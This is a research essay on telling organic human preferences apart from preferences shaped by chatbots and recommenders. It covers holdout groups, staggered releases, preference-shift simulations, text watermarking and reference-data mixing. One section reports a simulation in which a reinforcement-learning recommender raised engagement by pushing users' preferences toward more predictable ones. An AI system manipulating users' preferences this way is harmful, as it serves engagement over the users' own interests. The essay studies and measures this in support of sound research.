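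The developer could assume a limit on how many people changed their answers. If the chatbot changed at most 10% of the answers, the organic share is between 60% and 80%, or between 60% and 70% if there was no backlash. The limit is hard to justify. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of brief conversations, so their results can't be used to set a limit for a year of use.

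Data from people who have never used a chatbot can narrow the range further. Suppose 80% of the population uses one, and 75% of users and 50% of non-users prefer the conciliatory letter, which makes 70% overall. The organic share would be 50% if users and non-users were alike to begin with. Jun and Lee assume only that the people who ended up exposed were at least as likely as the others to prefer that letter without exposure. If that holds and there is no backlash, the organic share for the whole population is between 50% and 70%, so influence could have added anywhere from zero to 20 points.

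A range like this is most useful when its upper limit is low. Jun and Lee applied the method to surveys taken around 56 televised election debates in seven countries. They found that watching a debate made people at most 0.7 percentage points more likely to vote as they had said they would, and that the persuasion rate was at most about 3%. For chatbots, the assumption about who is exposed could easily be wrong. People who tend to be harsh may use a chatbot because they need help being polite, in which case users originally liked conciliatory letters less than non-users did.

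### Holdout groups

A developer that keeps a random group of people away from its chatbot from the start can estimate uninfluenced preferences without assuming anything about who uses it. If 50% of a holdout group of 1,000 prefer the conciliatory letter, the estimated organic share is 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two letters' scores is then zero, compared with 0.85 when estimated from users' answers.

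The developer can use the holdout group to correct the average, but not individual labels. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) also defines a backward persuasion rate, the share of the people giving an answer after exposure who would not have given it otherwise. Here the rate is 20/70, so about 29% of the users who chose the conciliatory letter did so because of the chatbot. The developer can't tell which users these are, so it can't remove their labels.

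If there is backlash, even the 29% is only a minimum. A net shift of 20 points could mean that the chatbot persuaded 20% of people and pushed none the other way, or that it persuaded 50% and pushed 30% the other way. The organic share is 50% in both cases, so a developer who needs only that share can ignore backlash.

A developer can usually control who has access to the chatbot but not who uses it. If many people with access ignore it, the difference between people with and without access understates the chatbot's effect on those who use it. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) shows that, for yes-or-no answers, data on access and answers are enough to calculate the lowest possible persuasion rate, even without records of who received the message.

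Holdout groups are harder to interpret when their members have already used the chatbot. Suppose the developer asks a random group of users to stop using it. If the chatbot's 20-point influence faded as fast as in the persuasion experiments, with about two fifths of it left after each month, the share preferring the conciliatory letter would fall from 70% to 58% after one month and to about 53% after two. The developer could extrapolate from this decline that the share would level off at 50%.

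But the level at which answers settle equals the organic share only if the influence wears off completely. The same three readings would appear if the organic share were 45% and the chatbot had permanently added 5 points. Waiting can remove temporary influence but not a lasting shift in preferences.

### How influence reaches the holdout group

People in a holdout group live among people who use the system. When Twitter introduced its personalized feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a reverse-chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, to measure how much personalization increased the reach of political tweets. In Canada, personalization increased the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%.

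The people in the holdout group still saw what others shared from their personalized feeds, so Huszár and colleagues expect their figures to understate the effect. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve the personalized feed, which means the experiment changed the system it was measuring. The results cover what people saw and don't show whether anyone's political preferences changed.

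In the letter example, suppose people in the holdout group absorb a quarter of the chatbot's influence through contact with users. The holdout group's share is then 55%, and the developer estimates an influence of 15 points instead of 20. If conciliatory letters became so normal that everyone expected them, the two groups could give identical answers even though the chatbot had changed both.

Influence can also reach the holdout group through training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a large platform showed the treatment group more recently published content. The control group kept its old recommendation algorithm, but its users also began to consume more new content. Both algorithms learned from the same data, so the treatment group's clicks changed what the control group saw. Contact between friends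 is a less likely explanation because the experiment assigned whole countries to one group or the other.

A holdout group that keeps an older version of a chatbot would have this problem if the developer kept training that version on everyone's conversations. The leak can reverse the result of a comparison. Li and colleagues prove that a recommender that never tries anything new, and would do badly on its own, can look better than its rival when it learns from the rival's experiments. Training each system on separate data would prevent this, but each would learn from less data, and the company would have to maintain two sets of models.

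Leaks between people are harder to stop, but varying the share of users from town to town can help measure them. Suppose the developer gives the chatbot to a fifth of the people in some towns, half in others and four fifths in the rest. Among the people without it, 51%, 52.5% and 54% prefer the conciliatory letter. A straight line through these figures gives 50% for a town with no users. However, the relationship may not be a straight line, and people also read what residents of other towns write.

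### Staggered releases

When a company releases a product in some countries before others, the later countries can serve as a comparison group. Change.org, a petition website, fully launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in those three countries and in Australia. Access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words (49%) longer and made petitions 23% more similar to each other, but did not help petitions attract comments or signatures.

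The comparison assumes that petitions in all four countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool, which is more plausible because they did so before its release. Corpus and colleagues also assume that people in the two sets of countries used other AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to a similar extent. The comparison cancels out the influence of those other tools, so it estimates what petitions would have been like without Change.org's tool, not without any AI.

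The petitions don't show whether people wanted different things after the release. Before it, the most common verbs in petition titles were "stop" and "let". Afterward, verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common. But someone who asks the city to "implement" a ban on a building project may want the same thing she would earlier have asked for by telling it to "stop" the project.

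With surveys from before and after a release, the same design can estimate an organic preference. Suppose 40% of people in both an early and a late country prefer conciliatory letters before the release. Afterwards, the figure is 70% in the early country and 50% in the late one, which doesn't have the chatbot yet. The late country's 10-point rise is an estimate of how much the early country would have changed without the chatbot, so the estimated organic share in the early country is 50%.

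The answer becomes less certain if the countries start from different levels. Suppose the late country had gone from 10% to 20% instead. "Parallel" could then mean several things:

| What would have changed equally in both countries | Organic share in the early country | Influence of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The number of percentage points | 50% | +20 points |
| The odds of preferring a conciliatory letter | 60% | +10 points |
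| The share, in proportion to its starting level | 80% | −10 points |

Jun and Lee state their main assumption in percentage points and use odds as a check. Data from after the release can't show which scale is right, because by then nobody can observe the early country without the chatbot. Choosing countries that start from similar levels largely avoids the problem.

This design can measure lasting attitudes as well as writing. Jun and Lee apply it to a Chinese reform of political education that reached provinces in different years, using a survey of students who had since entered Peking University. Most of the opportunity to apply it to general-purpose chatbots has passed, because people in most countries can already use them. A staggered release in 2026 can measure what a new feature adds to the influence chatbots have already had on people.

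### Measuring a platform's effect from its logs

Outside researchers usually can't run experiments on a platform, so they work with records of what it recommended and what people watched. A recommender bases its choices on what a user watched before, so people with the same history tend to get the same recommendations. Researchers then can't compare them with people who had the same history but got different recommendations, which is a failure of positivity.

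Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, show that outside events can supply the missing variation. They model a user's consumption *x* in the week after week *t* as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + g(u_t) + \xi_{t+1},$$

and the platform's recommendations *u* in that same week as

$$u_{t+1} = h(x_{t+1}) + r(u_t).$$

The function *f* describes how far interest carries over from the previous week, *g* is the effect of recommendations, and $\xi_{t+1}$ is an outside shock, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin that sends people to videos about cryptocurrency. The functions *h* and *r* describe how the platform responds to what people watch and to its own earlier recommendations. Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two consecutive weeks are enough to identify *g*, provided the platform responds to them, and that one shock generally isn't enough.

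For example, two viewers both watched four hours of cryptocurrency videos this week. The first had also watched a lot last week, so the platform still recommends 20 such videos to her and only 10 to the second. Last week's shock caused this difference in recommendations, and this week's shock brought their viewing to the same level. If the first watches five hours next week and the second watches four, the ten extra recommendations account for the extra hour.

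The argument assumes that last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's viewing and recommendations. A preference shift can break that assumption. If last week's videos gave the first viewer a deeper interest that this week's four hours don't reveal, the method would attribute the extra hour to the new recommendations. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding long-term habits to the description of each user, but every addition makes comparable users harder to find. They tested this on avocado prices and sales in the United States, which have the same structure. When they controlled for sales in the past one or three periods, they could always find comparable cases. When they controlled for nine, 26% of the data at high prices had no comparable cases.

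*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) separates the recommender's effect from the user's choices. Several bots first watch the same sequence of videos, so YouTube's recommender treats them as having the same tastes. One bot then keeps watching what a real user watched, while the others pick from the recommendations by fixed rules. The difference in partisanship between the first bot's videos and the others' measures how much of the user's consumption comes from their own choices. However, those choices may reflect years of earlier recommendations, and the method can't measure how videos change a user's tastes because bots have none.

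### Simulating a different history

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to estimate users' preferences, including what they would have been under a different recommender. They treat a user's preferences $u_t$ as a hidden state that can change after every interaction. The logs contain only the list of items $s_t$ the recommender showed and the item $x_t$ the user chose.

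To get from choices to preferences, they assume that they know how people choose. Their model is

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u_t},$$

where $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of the list made up of that type of item, $x \cdot u_t$ is how much the user values it, and $\beta$ is how consistently she picks what she values most. With two equally common types of item, this is the Bradley-Terry model with an extra factor for consistency.

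They then train a neural network on past interactions. It takes everything a user has seen and chosen so far and estimates the probability of each possible set of preferences she might have next. The choice model converts these into a prediction of her next choice:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid \text{history}).$$

Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones, without anyone having to specify what the preferences were or how they change.

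The trained network can simulate how users would respond to a recommender that the company has never deployed. The new recommender produces a list, and the network predicts what the user would choose. The simulation adds that choice to her history and repeats the process. Users in the logs had already used the old recommender, so Carroll and colleagues train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from her later choices. A third network starts from those preferences and estimates how they would have developed under another recommender.

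The simulation also needs a baseline recommender that represents no influence. Ideally, users could look through everything available and choose freely. Carroll and colleagues approximate this with a recommender that shows items at random, and they call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

### What the simulations found

Real preferences can't be observed, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and let it drift towards whatever the user expected to find satisfying in future lists. Users were most predictable at one point on the circle, where a recommender could get the most engagement. When recommendations were random, most users drifted towards a different point.

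The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximizes engagement at the next step only, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize it over the whole interaction. They scored the items that users chose by three sets of preferences and added up the results:

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
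| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the three scores combined, reinforcement learning did 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which did 40% worse than the one with the penalty. Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement by shifting users toward the preferences that made them most predictable, but by their original preferences, the items they ended up choosing had no value. The percentages depend on weighting the three scores equally, so they matter less than the pattern. The penalized recommender was also trained to maximize the same three scores, so it was likely to come first.

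These totals use the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers trained recommenders on the network's simulated users and scored them with its estimates, the recommenders ranked in the same order, but the totals were less reliable. The estimated total for the unpenalized recommender was 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. For the penalized one, the estimate was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The method was thus least accurate for the recommender that shifted preferences most, which is the one a developer would most need to detect.

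The researchers also gave the network a choice model with incorrect values of $\beta$. When the values were moderately wrong, the network still predicted preferences about as well as a method given the exact way preferences change. Larger errors made its predictions worse. The incorrect choice model also predicted choices less well, so a developer could look for a better one by comparing predictions with real choices.

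That check can't catch every error. Suppose a user used to pick political videos over cooking videos 56% of the time and now picks them 73% of the time. If $\beta$ is fixed at 1, the difference in how much she values the two has grown from 0.25 to 1. But the difference may have stayed at 0.25 while she became more consistent, with $\beta$ rising from 1 to 4. Both explanations fit her choices exactly, but only the first involves a change in her preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce the same choices. In their tests, restricting the form that estimated preferences could take was enough to avoid the problem.

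The training data were also unusually helpful. About 40% of the simulated lists were exactly what the random recommender would have shown, and most of the others came from random choices among a fixed set of lists. The data therefore contained plenty of evidence about how people behave under the baseline, whereas a real platform's logs contain little or none.

### From recommenders to chatbots

No comparably varied data exists for chatbots. A company deploys a few versions at a time, usually trained in similar ways to please similar users. If every version has been polite, the logs contain no data on what people come to want after months with a blunt one. A network trained on those logs could only extrapolate. Even in the simulations, the network's estimates were worst for a recommender unlike those in its training data.

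There is also no obvious random chatbot to serve as a baseline. One that picked words at random would produce gibberish, and one that picked at random from a normal chatbot's answers would keep that chatbot's tendencies. A developer could write answers in several styles and show them at random, but the "natural" preference would then depend on which styles the developer included. People may get used to blunt letters if they see them half of the time, but not if they see them a tenth of the time. A group of people with no chatbot would be a better baseline, and the developer could measure their preferences directly.

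The choice model is another obstacle because chatbot users rarely pick from a list, and their other reactions are ambiguous. Side-by-side comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model, but most conversations don't include any.

Finally, each company sees only its own conversations. Suppose the tenant's liking for compromise rises by 10 points in a year, 4 because of this chatbot and 6 because of a rival's. If people who use one chatbot heavily also use the other heavily, the network will attribute most of the change to this chatbot. If use of the two is unrelated, the network will count the rival's 6 points as natural change. Working backwards to her initial preferences doesn't help either, because the logs start when she signed up, and she may have used other chatbots for years by then.

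### Experiments on chatbot users

The studies of real chatbot users so far are simpler. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured the values of 200 people before and after conversations about dilemmas, with 50 people in each of four conditions and chatbots from three providers. It found that the conversations shifted people's priorities towards more personal concerns, but only temporarily. This is encouraging because a developer could recover organic preferences by waiting for a temporary shift to fade. But a simple comparison of two groups of 50 can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Measuring the same people several times makes the test more sensitive, though it could still miss a small lasting change.

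Qiu and colleagues' analysis of chatbot logs did not establish what caused the fall in diversity. They argue that companies with their own chatbots are well placed to run randomized experiments. Outside researchers could run them without the company's cooperation by using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for a random group of users.

Such experiments would still start with people who have used chatbots for years. In the example at the start, suppose chatbots have already persuaded everyone they can, raising the share that prefers conciliatory letters from 50% to 70%. A researcher who now randomly assigns half of these people to more conversations would find 70% in both groups and estimate an influence of zero. A small effect in 2026 could mean that chatbots have little influence on what people want, or that most of their influence has already occurred.

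## What should be recorded and collected to keep the two apart?

A researcher who starts in 2026 can't go back and ask people what they wanted before they used chatbots. Many of the corrections described so far fail for lack of some fact that would have been cheap to record at the time, such as whether a chatbot drafted a post or how likely a film was to appear on the screen. The facts worth recording depend on the channel:

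| Channel | What to record in advance | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | What the system showed and with what probability, including some random choices | Anything the system never shows |
| Anchoring | A judgement made before the person sees a score, draft or answer | The effect of earlier sessions |
| Authorship | Watermarks, logs of the model's outputs, dated copies of old text | Heavily rewritten text and unmarked text from other models |
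| Delegation | Who is answering, and which AI tools they use | Tools that people don't disclose |
| Preference shift | Repeated answers from the same people, starting before exposure | Changes that happened before the first answer |

### Marking text as the model writes it

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's word choices to make the text recognisable later. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the method Google uses in its Gemini chatbot.

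Suppose a model writing a letter has reached the words "I would be" and is equally likely to continue with "glad" or "happy". SynthID-Text combines the previous four tokens with a secret key to give every possible next token a random-looking score of 0 or 1. It draws two tokens using the model's own probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. The full method is a knockout tournament that starts with more tokens and uses new scores in each round.

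The watermark doesn't make "glad" more common overall, because a different context may give "happy" the higher score. If a token has probability *p*, the chance that both draws produce it is $p^2$. The chance that exactly one does is $2p(1-p)$, and the token then wins half of the time. Averaged over contexts, its chance of being the next token is $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$, the same as without the watermark.

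Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores and average them over the text. In human text the average is about 0.5. After one round of the tournament, the expected score of the chosen token is

$$\frac12 + \frac14\Big(1 - \sum_v p_v^2\Big),$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of each possible token *v*. For two equally likely words, this is 0.625. Over 200 such choices, the average would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the level for human text. But if only one token in ten offers a choice like this and the rest are certain, the text needs 20,000 tokens to give the same confidence. More rounds provide more evidence, though each one uses up some of the available randomness.

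Watermark detection is fairly weak for short texts. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two small open models. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On computer code, the AUC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, barely better than guessing. By comparison, Desai and colleagues asked the language model Gemini 4 Carbon who had written various texts, and it recognised 97% of the fully machine-written ones without using a watermark. The versions of SynthID-Text that Google and Anthropic have deployed may be stronger than the open-source one, but outsiders can't inspect their settings.

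A watermark still has advantages over a detector based on style. Human text gets a high watermark score only by chance, so a developer can set the false-positive rate in advance, and people writing in a second language should be no more likely than others to be flagged by mistake. A match also identifies the company whose model was involved, which a developer needs to know if it wants data that its own models haven't shaped.

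### Which text carries a mark

European law has made watermarks much more common. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, and the European Commission counted about 190 signatories to a voluntary code of practice on how to do it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3, but text those models generated before watermarking began remains unmarked. OpenAI was concentrating on images and audio rather than text, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

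The code requires watermarks only in text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), according to law firm Freshfields' summary, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Many of the reviews and comments in which people say what they like are shorter than that.

Each company also has its own key, so a developer can't yet check a page for every model's watermark at once. The code gives signatories until February 2, 2027, to make their detectors work together. It guarantees free, unlimited checks to regulators, journalists, independent researchers and others, but Freshfields does not list rival developers among them. A developer with a billion web pages to check might therefore have to pay or negotiate. People who run open models on their own computers can also leave out the watermark.

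A watermark match shows that a model probably chose many of the words, but it doesn't show whose ideas they express. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. Light proofreading by Claude may change too few words for the watermark to be detected, and a complete rewrite of watermarked text removes the watermark.

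### Traces in the next model

A developer may also want to know whether watermarked text got past its filters and into a finished model. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) shows how to test for this. The test works because the watermark's key gives the possible next tokens the same scores whenever the same few tokens come before them. If "glad" scores high after a certain phrase, a model trained on the watermarked text becomes slightly more likely to write "glad" there too.

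The effect is too faint to detect in a few answers, so the researchers fed watermarked passages to the suspect model, recorded its most likely next token at each point, and scored 225,000 of these predictions with the key. They counted each combination of context and prediction only once and left out contexts that had already appeared in the passage, where the model might be copying. Without these precautions, the test also flagged models that had never been trained on watermarked text.

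They tried this on Meta's Llama 1, which they had fine-tuned on 100,000 instructions and answers. When a watermarked model had written 5% of these, the test gave a *p*-value below 1 in 100,000, even without using the training texts. When they could see only the model's answers and not its internal probabilities, they needed 10%. Further training on human text weakened the trace but didn't remove it.

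The trace also weakens when the scores depend on more of the preceding tokens, since each particular sequence then recurs less often. In one test on a model trained only on watermarked text, the typical *p*-value was about $10^{-44}$ with one preceding token but only 0.04 with four, as in the SynthID-Text experiments. A larger test can partly make up for this. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) clearly detected SynthID-Text's trace with three preceding tokens after scoring more than a million predictions, though again all the fine-tuning data carried the watermark.

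A developer can therefore check a filter by applying its own key to its newest model. A strong trace would mean that a good deal of marked text got through. The *p*-value indicates how confident the developer can be that there is a trace, but it doesn't measure how much the text influenced the model's opinions. A missing trace is weaker evidence, because someone may have reworded a chatbot's argument before posting it, and the model could then learn the argument without the watermark.

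### Searching a developer's own outputs

A developer that keeps everything its chatbot writes can check new text against those records. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) tested a search that finds the stored answer most similar to a new text and flags the text if the two share enough words. After another model had heavily reworded 300-token answers, the search still caught 96% to 98% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%, while an early watermark caught 51% to 56%.

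Those tests searched only 3,000 stored answers. With 15 million, the search caught 97% of reworded passages based on books and 80% of those based on Wikipedia. A popular chatbot can produce 15 million answers within days, and a larger store contains more chance matches with human writing. The search worked best on texts of at least 50 tokens, so it could cover many comments that are too short for the EU's watermarking rule. It caught fewer than a quarter of reworded 20-token texts.

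Speed is another obstacle. The researchers estimated that one search through ChatGPT's outputs would take 130 seconds on a laptop. At that rate, checking an average Common Crawl snapshot would take one laptop about 6,500 years. A developer would need a much faster search or would have to check only pages already suspected of containing ChatGPT's output.

Logs can also contain the user's side of the conversation, which no detector can recover from a web page. If the tenant pasted in an angry note and asked the chatbot to tidy it into a letter, the log shows that the complaint was hers. If she asked only for "a letter about my rent", the chatbot supplied the arguments too. A developer could keep the first letter as evidence of what tenants care about and discard the second.

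Logging would reduce users' privacy because the company would have to keep their conversations for years. The EU code makes logging optional, and the news standards body IPTC notes that logging requires a registry database. A company's logs also omit text generated by its rivals' models or by open models running on users' own computers.

### Text from before chatbots

Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 needs no detector if its date is reliable. The date printed on a web page isn't enough, since the owner may have changed the text later. A copy that an archive saved at the time is much better evidence.

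Printed books have reliable dates too, and AI companies have been buying them in bulk. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (roughly, "AI companies are buying up old books"), which draws on 404 Media's reporting, describes orders of 1,000 to a million second-hand books. Workers cut off the spines, scan the pages and destroy what is left. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in about a year. The supplier, ISBNdb, advertises books from before 2022 as free of machine-written text. Companies may also want printed books for legal reasons, since a US judge ruled that Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought was fair use.

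The buyers apparently don't care about subject or author, but nearly all the books they order have an ISBN, the identification number that publishers began using around 1970. Even a random sample of books with ISBNs would represent people who published books, not the much larger group of people who use chatbots.

Old text also goes out of date. In the staggered-release example, the organic share preferring conciliatory letters was 50%. An archive from before the release would give 40%, 10 points too low, and a survey taken afterwards would give 70%, 20 points too high. The archive is closer here only because the chatbot changed opinions more than other events did. The archive also contains no answers to questions that nobody had asked yet, such as whether a chatbot should remember its conversations.

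Text from 2015 is organic only with respect to later systems. Search engines already affected which pages people found and how publishers wrote headlines, and recommenders affected which films people reviewed. The Netflix and MovieLens ratings that Sinha and colleagues tried to correct all predate ChatGPT.

### Recording how each judgement came about

Developers have to collect judgements of a chatbot's answers as they go, because old books don't contain any. For every judgement, a developer could log the prompt, all the answers shown and their order, the model version, any score or draft the person could see, and the probability that the system would show what it did. The correction for feedback loops by Krauth and colleagues depends on such probabilities, which a company can't recalculate once it has deleted the old model.

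Logging alone doesn't help with answers that almost never appear, such as a blunt letter that the chatbot writes once in 10,000 attempts. In 2% of suitable conversations, the developer could pick the style of the answer at random from five, one of them blunt. Blunt letters would then appear about 41 times in 10,000 attempts, and the weight of each would fall from 10,000 to about 244. The developer would still have to ask a random sample of these users to judge the answers, because most people give no feedback.

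Google has already used random assignment on a much larger scale. To test SynthID-Text, Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of Gemini's queries to a watermarked model and compared the feedback on about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down were almost identical. Only the watermark varied, so the experiment doesn't show which kinds of answer people prefer. The same system could randomly assign different styles, but some users would get answers that suit them less well, which is easier to justify for a letter about rent than for a medical emergency.

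To measure anchoring, a developer can ask for a judgement before showing anything that might influence it. Suppose a user rates a film 3 stars, then sees a prediction of 4.5 and changes her rating to 3.6. If anchoring is modelled simply, with the final rating as a weighted average of her first rating and the prediction, her weight on the prediction is (3.6 − 3)/(4.5 − 3) = 0.4. A site that logs only the final rating can't calculate this. People may also stick to their first answer to be consistent, so the developer should ask only a random half of users for a first rating and check whether the final ratings differ between the halves.

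People can't rate a chatbot's answer before seeing it, but they can first choose between two human-written letters or write a few lines of their own. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, even people's initial answers in each round moved towards the classifier's bias as the session went on, so the cleanest judgements are those made before any AI answer appears in the session.

Detecting delegation and preference shift requires knowing more about the person. A developer could recruit a panel, verify its members' identities, ask permission to record their AI use, and give them the same questions every few months. Verification prevents one person from running ten accounts, but it doesn't show that members made each choice themselves, so the developer would also need to supervise some sessions.

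Sehgal and colleagues' study of ChatGPT histories showed that some people will share such records, but a panel would need records from every AI service its members use. The developer could then see, for example, which members had discussed rent disputes with a chatbot since the last survey, and whether their answers had changed more than other members'. Dropping these people from the panel would be simpler, but the remaining members might differ from them in other ways.

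A panel started now can't show what most of its members wanted before chatbots, but it can provide a baseline for products that don't exist yet. If a company plans to let its chatbot pay users' bills, it can ask panel members, before anyone has tried the feature, how much control they want to keep.

### When the model and its users change together

Archives and panels can both supply reference data, a fixed body of human data that a developer mixes into each round of training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies how such data affect a model that learns from its users' choices and also changes what they want.

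In round *t*, the model produces output *x* with probability $p_t(x)$. A vector $\varphi(x)$ describes the output's features, such as its tone, and another vector $w_t$ describes what users want. The reward is their product, $r = w_t \cdot \varphi(x)$. Users see *K* outputs and pick one with probability proportional to $e^{\tau r}$, where $\tau$ is how sharply they choose. The next model trains on a mixture of picks and reference data:

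$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x).$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of the training data that comes from users' picks, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference data, and $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which the picks raise or lower the share of *x*. Users' preferences then move towards the average features of the new model's outputs, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$, at a speed set by $\beta$:

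$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

With no reference data ($\eta = 1$), a single output can take over. Wei and colleagues prove that any output with a large enough initial advantage will do so, provided no other output has the same features.

Suppose a chatbot writes only blunt or conciliatory letters, users compare them two at a time with a sharpness of 1, and their preferences immediately adjust to the chatbot's latest mix ($\beta = 1$). If 55% of the letters are conciliatory at the start, 86% are conciliatory after ten rounds and 99.9% after twenty. If 45% are conciliatory at the start, the share of blunt letters grows just as quickly.

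Adding reference data to the training data moves the chatbot's mix of styles back toward the mix in the reference data. In this example, suppose half of the reference letters are conciliatory. If reference letters make up at least 20% of the training data, the chatbot always returns to an even split. If they make up only 10%, it settles at about 87% or 13% conciliatory, depending on which style led early.

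For the general model, Wei and colleagues prove that there is one stable outcome, which the system reaches from any starting point, if

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}.$$

The two constants limit how strongly the picks can respond to a change in the model ($L_p$) and in users' preferences ($L_w$). At a sharpness of 1, $L_p$ is about 139. If preferences were fixed, only $L_p$ would matter, and the guarantee would require more than 99.3% of the training data to be reference data. When preferences can change, the two constants add up to about 357, and the requirement rises to more than 99.7%.

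No developer that wants to learn from its users could accept that, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary. The chatbot with two styles needed only 20% reference data. If users picked at random ($\tau = 0$), any amount above zero would be enough, but the formula would still require more than 83%.

The experiments also stayed stable with far less reference data than the formula requires. In one, an image generator trained for 20 rounds on pictures picked by simulated users with a sharpness of 5. At that sharpness, the guarantee holds only if at most about one training picture in ten billion is a picked one. With no reference data and users who initially liked airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When 90% of the training data were reference pictures spread evenly over ten categories, the output stayed close to even, whether users initially liked airplanes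 or cats. But the simulated preferences moved only 1% of the remaining distance each round, so the starting preference still had 82% of the weight at the end, and the test was too short to show where preferences would settle.

A stable outcome may not be organic, because it depends on the reference data rather than on what users first wanted. Suppose half of the training data is reference letters from an old archive, and 60% of those letters are conciliatory. The chatbot with two styles then settles at 63% conciliatory, and so do its users' preferences, even if nearly all users originally wanted blunt letters. A survey at that point would show that users' preferences match the chatbot's output. Recent letters would be more current than the archive, but many of their writers would already have used chatbots.

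Wei and colleagues treat this dependence as a way to steer the system. They wanted each of four image categories to keep at least 8% of the output. Evenly spread reference data failed to achieve this when it made up half of the training data, but a mixture weighted towards the four categories succeeded with only a third. A developer could use the same method to keep a minority opinion from disappearing, or to promote an opinion it favors.
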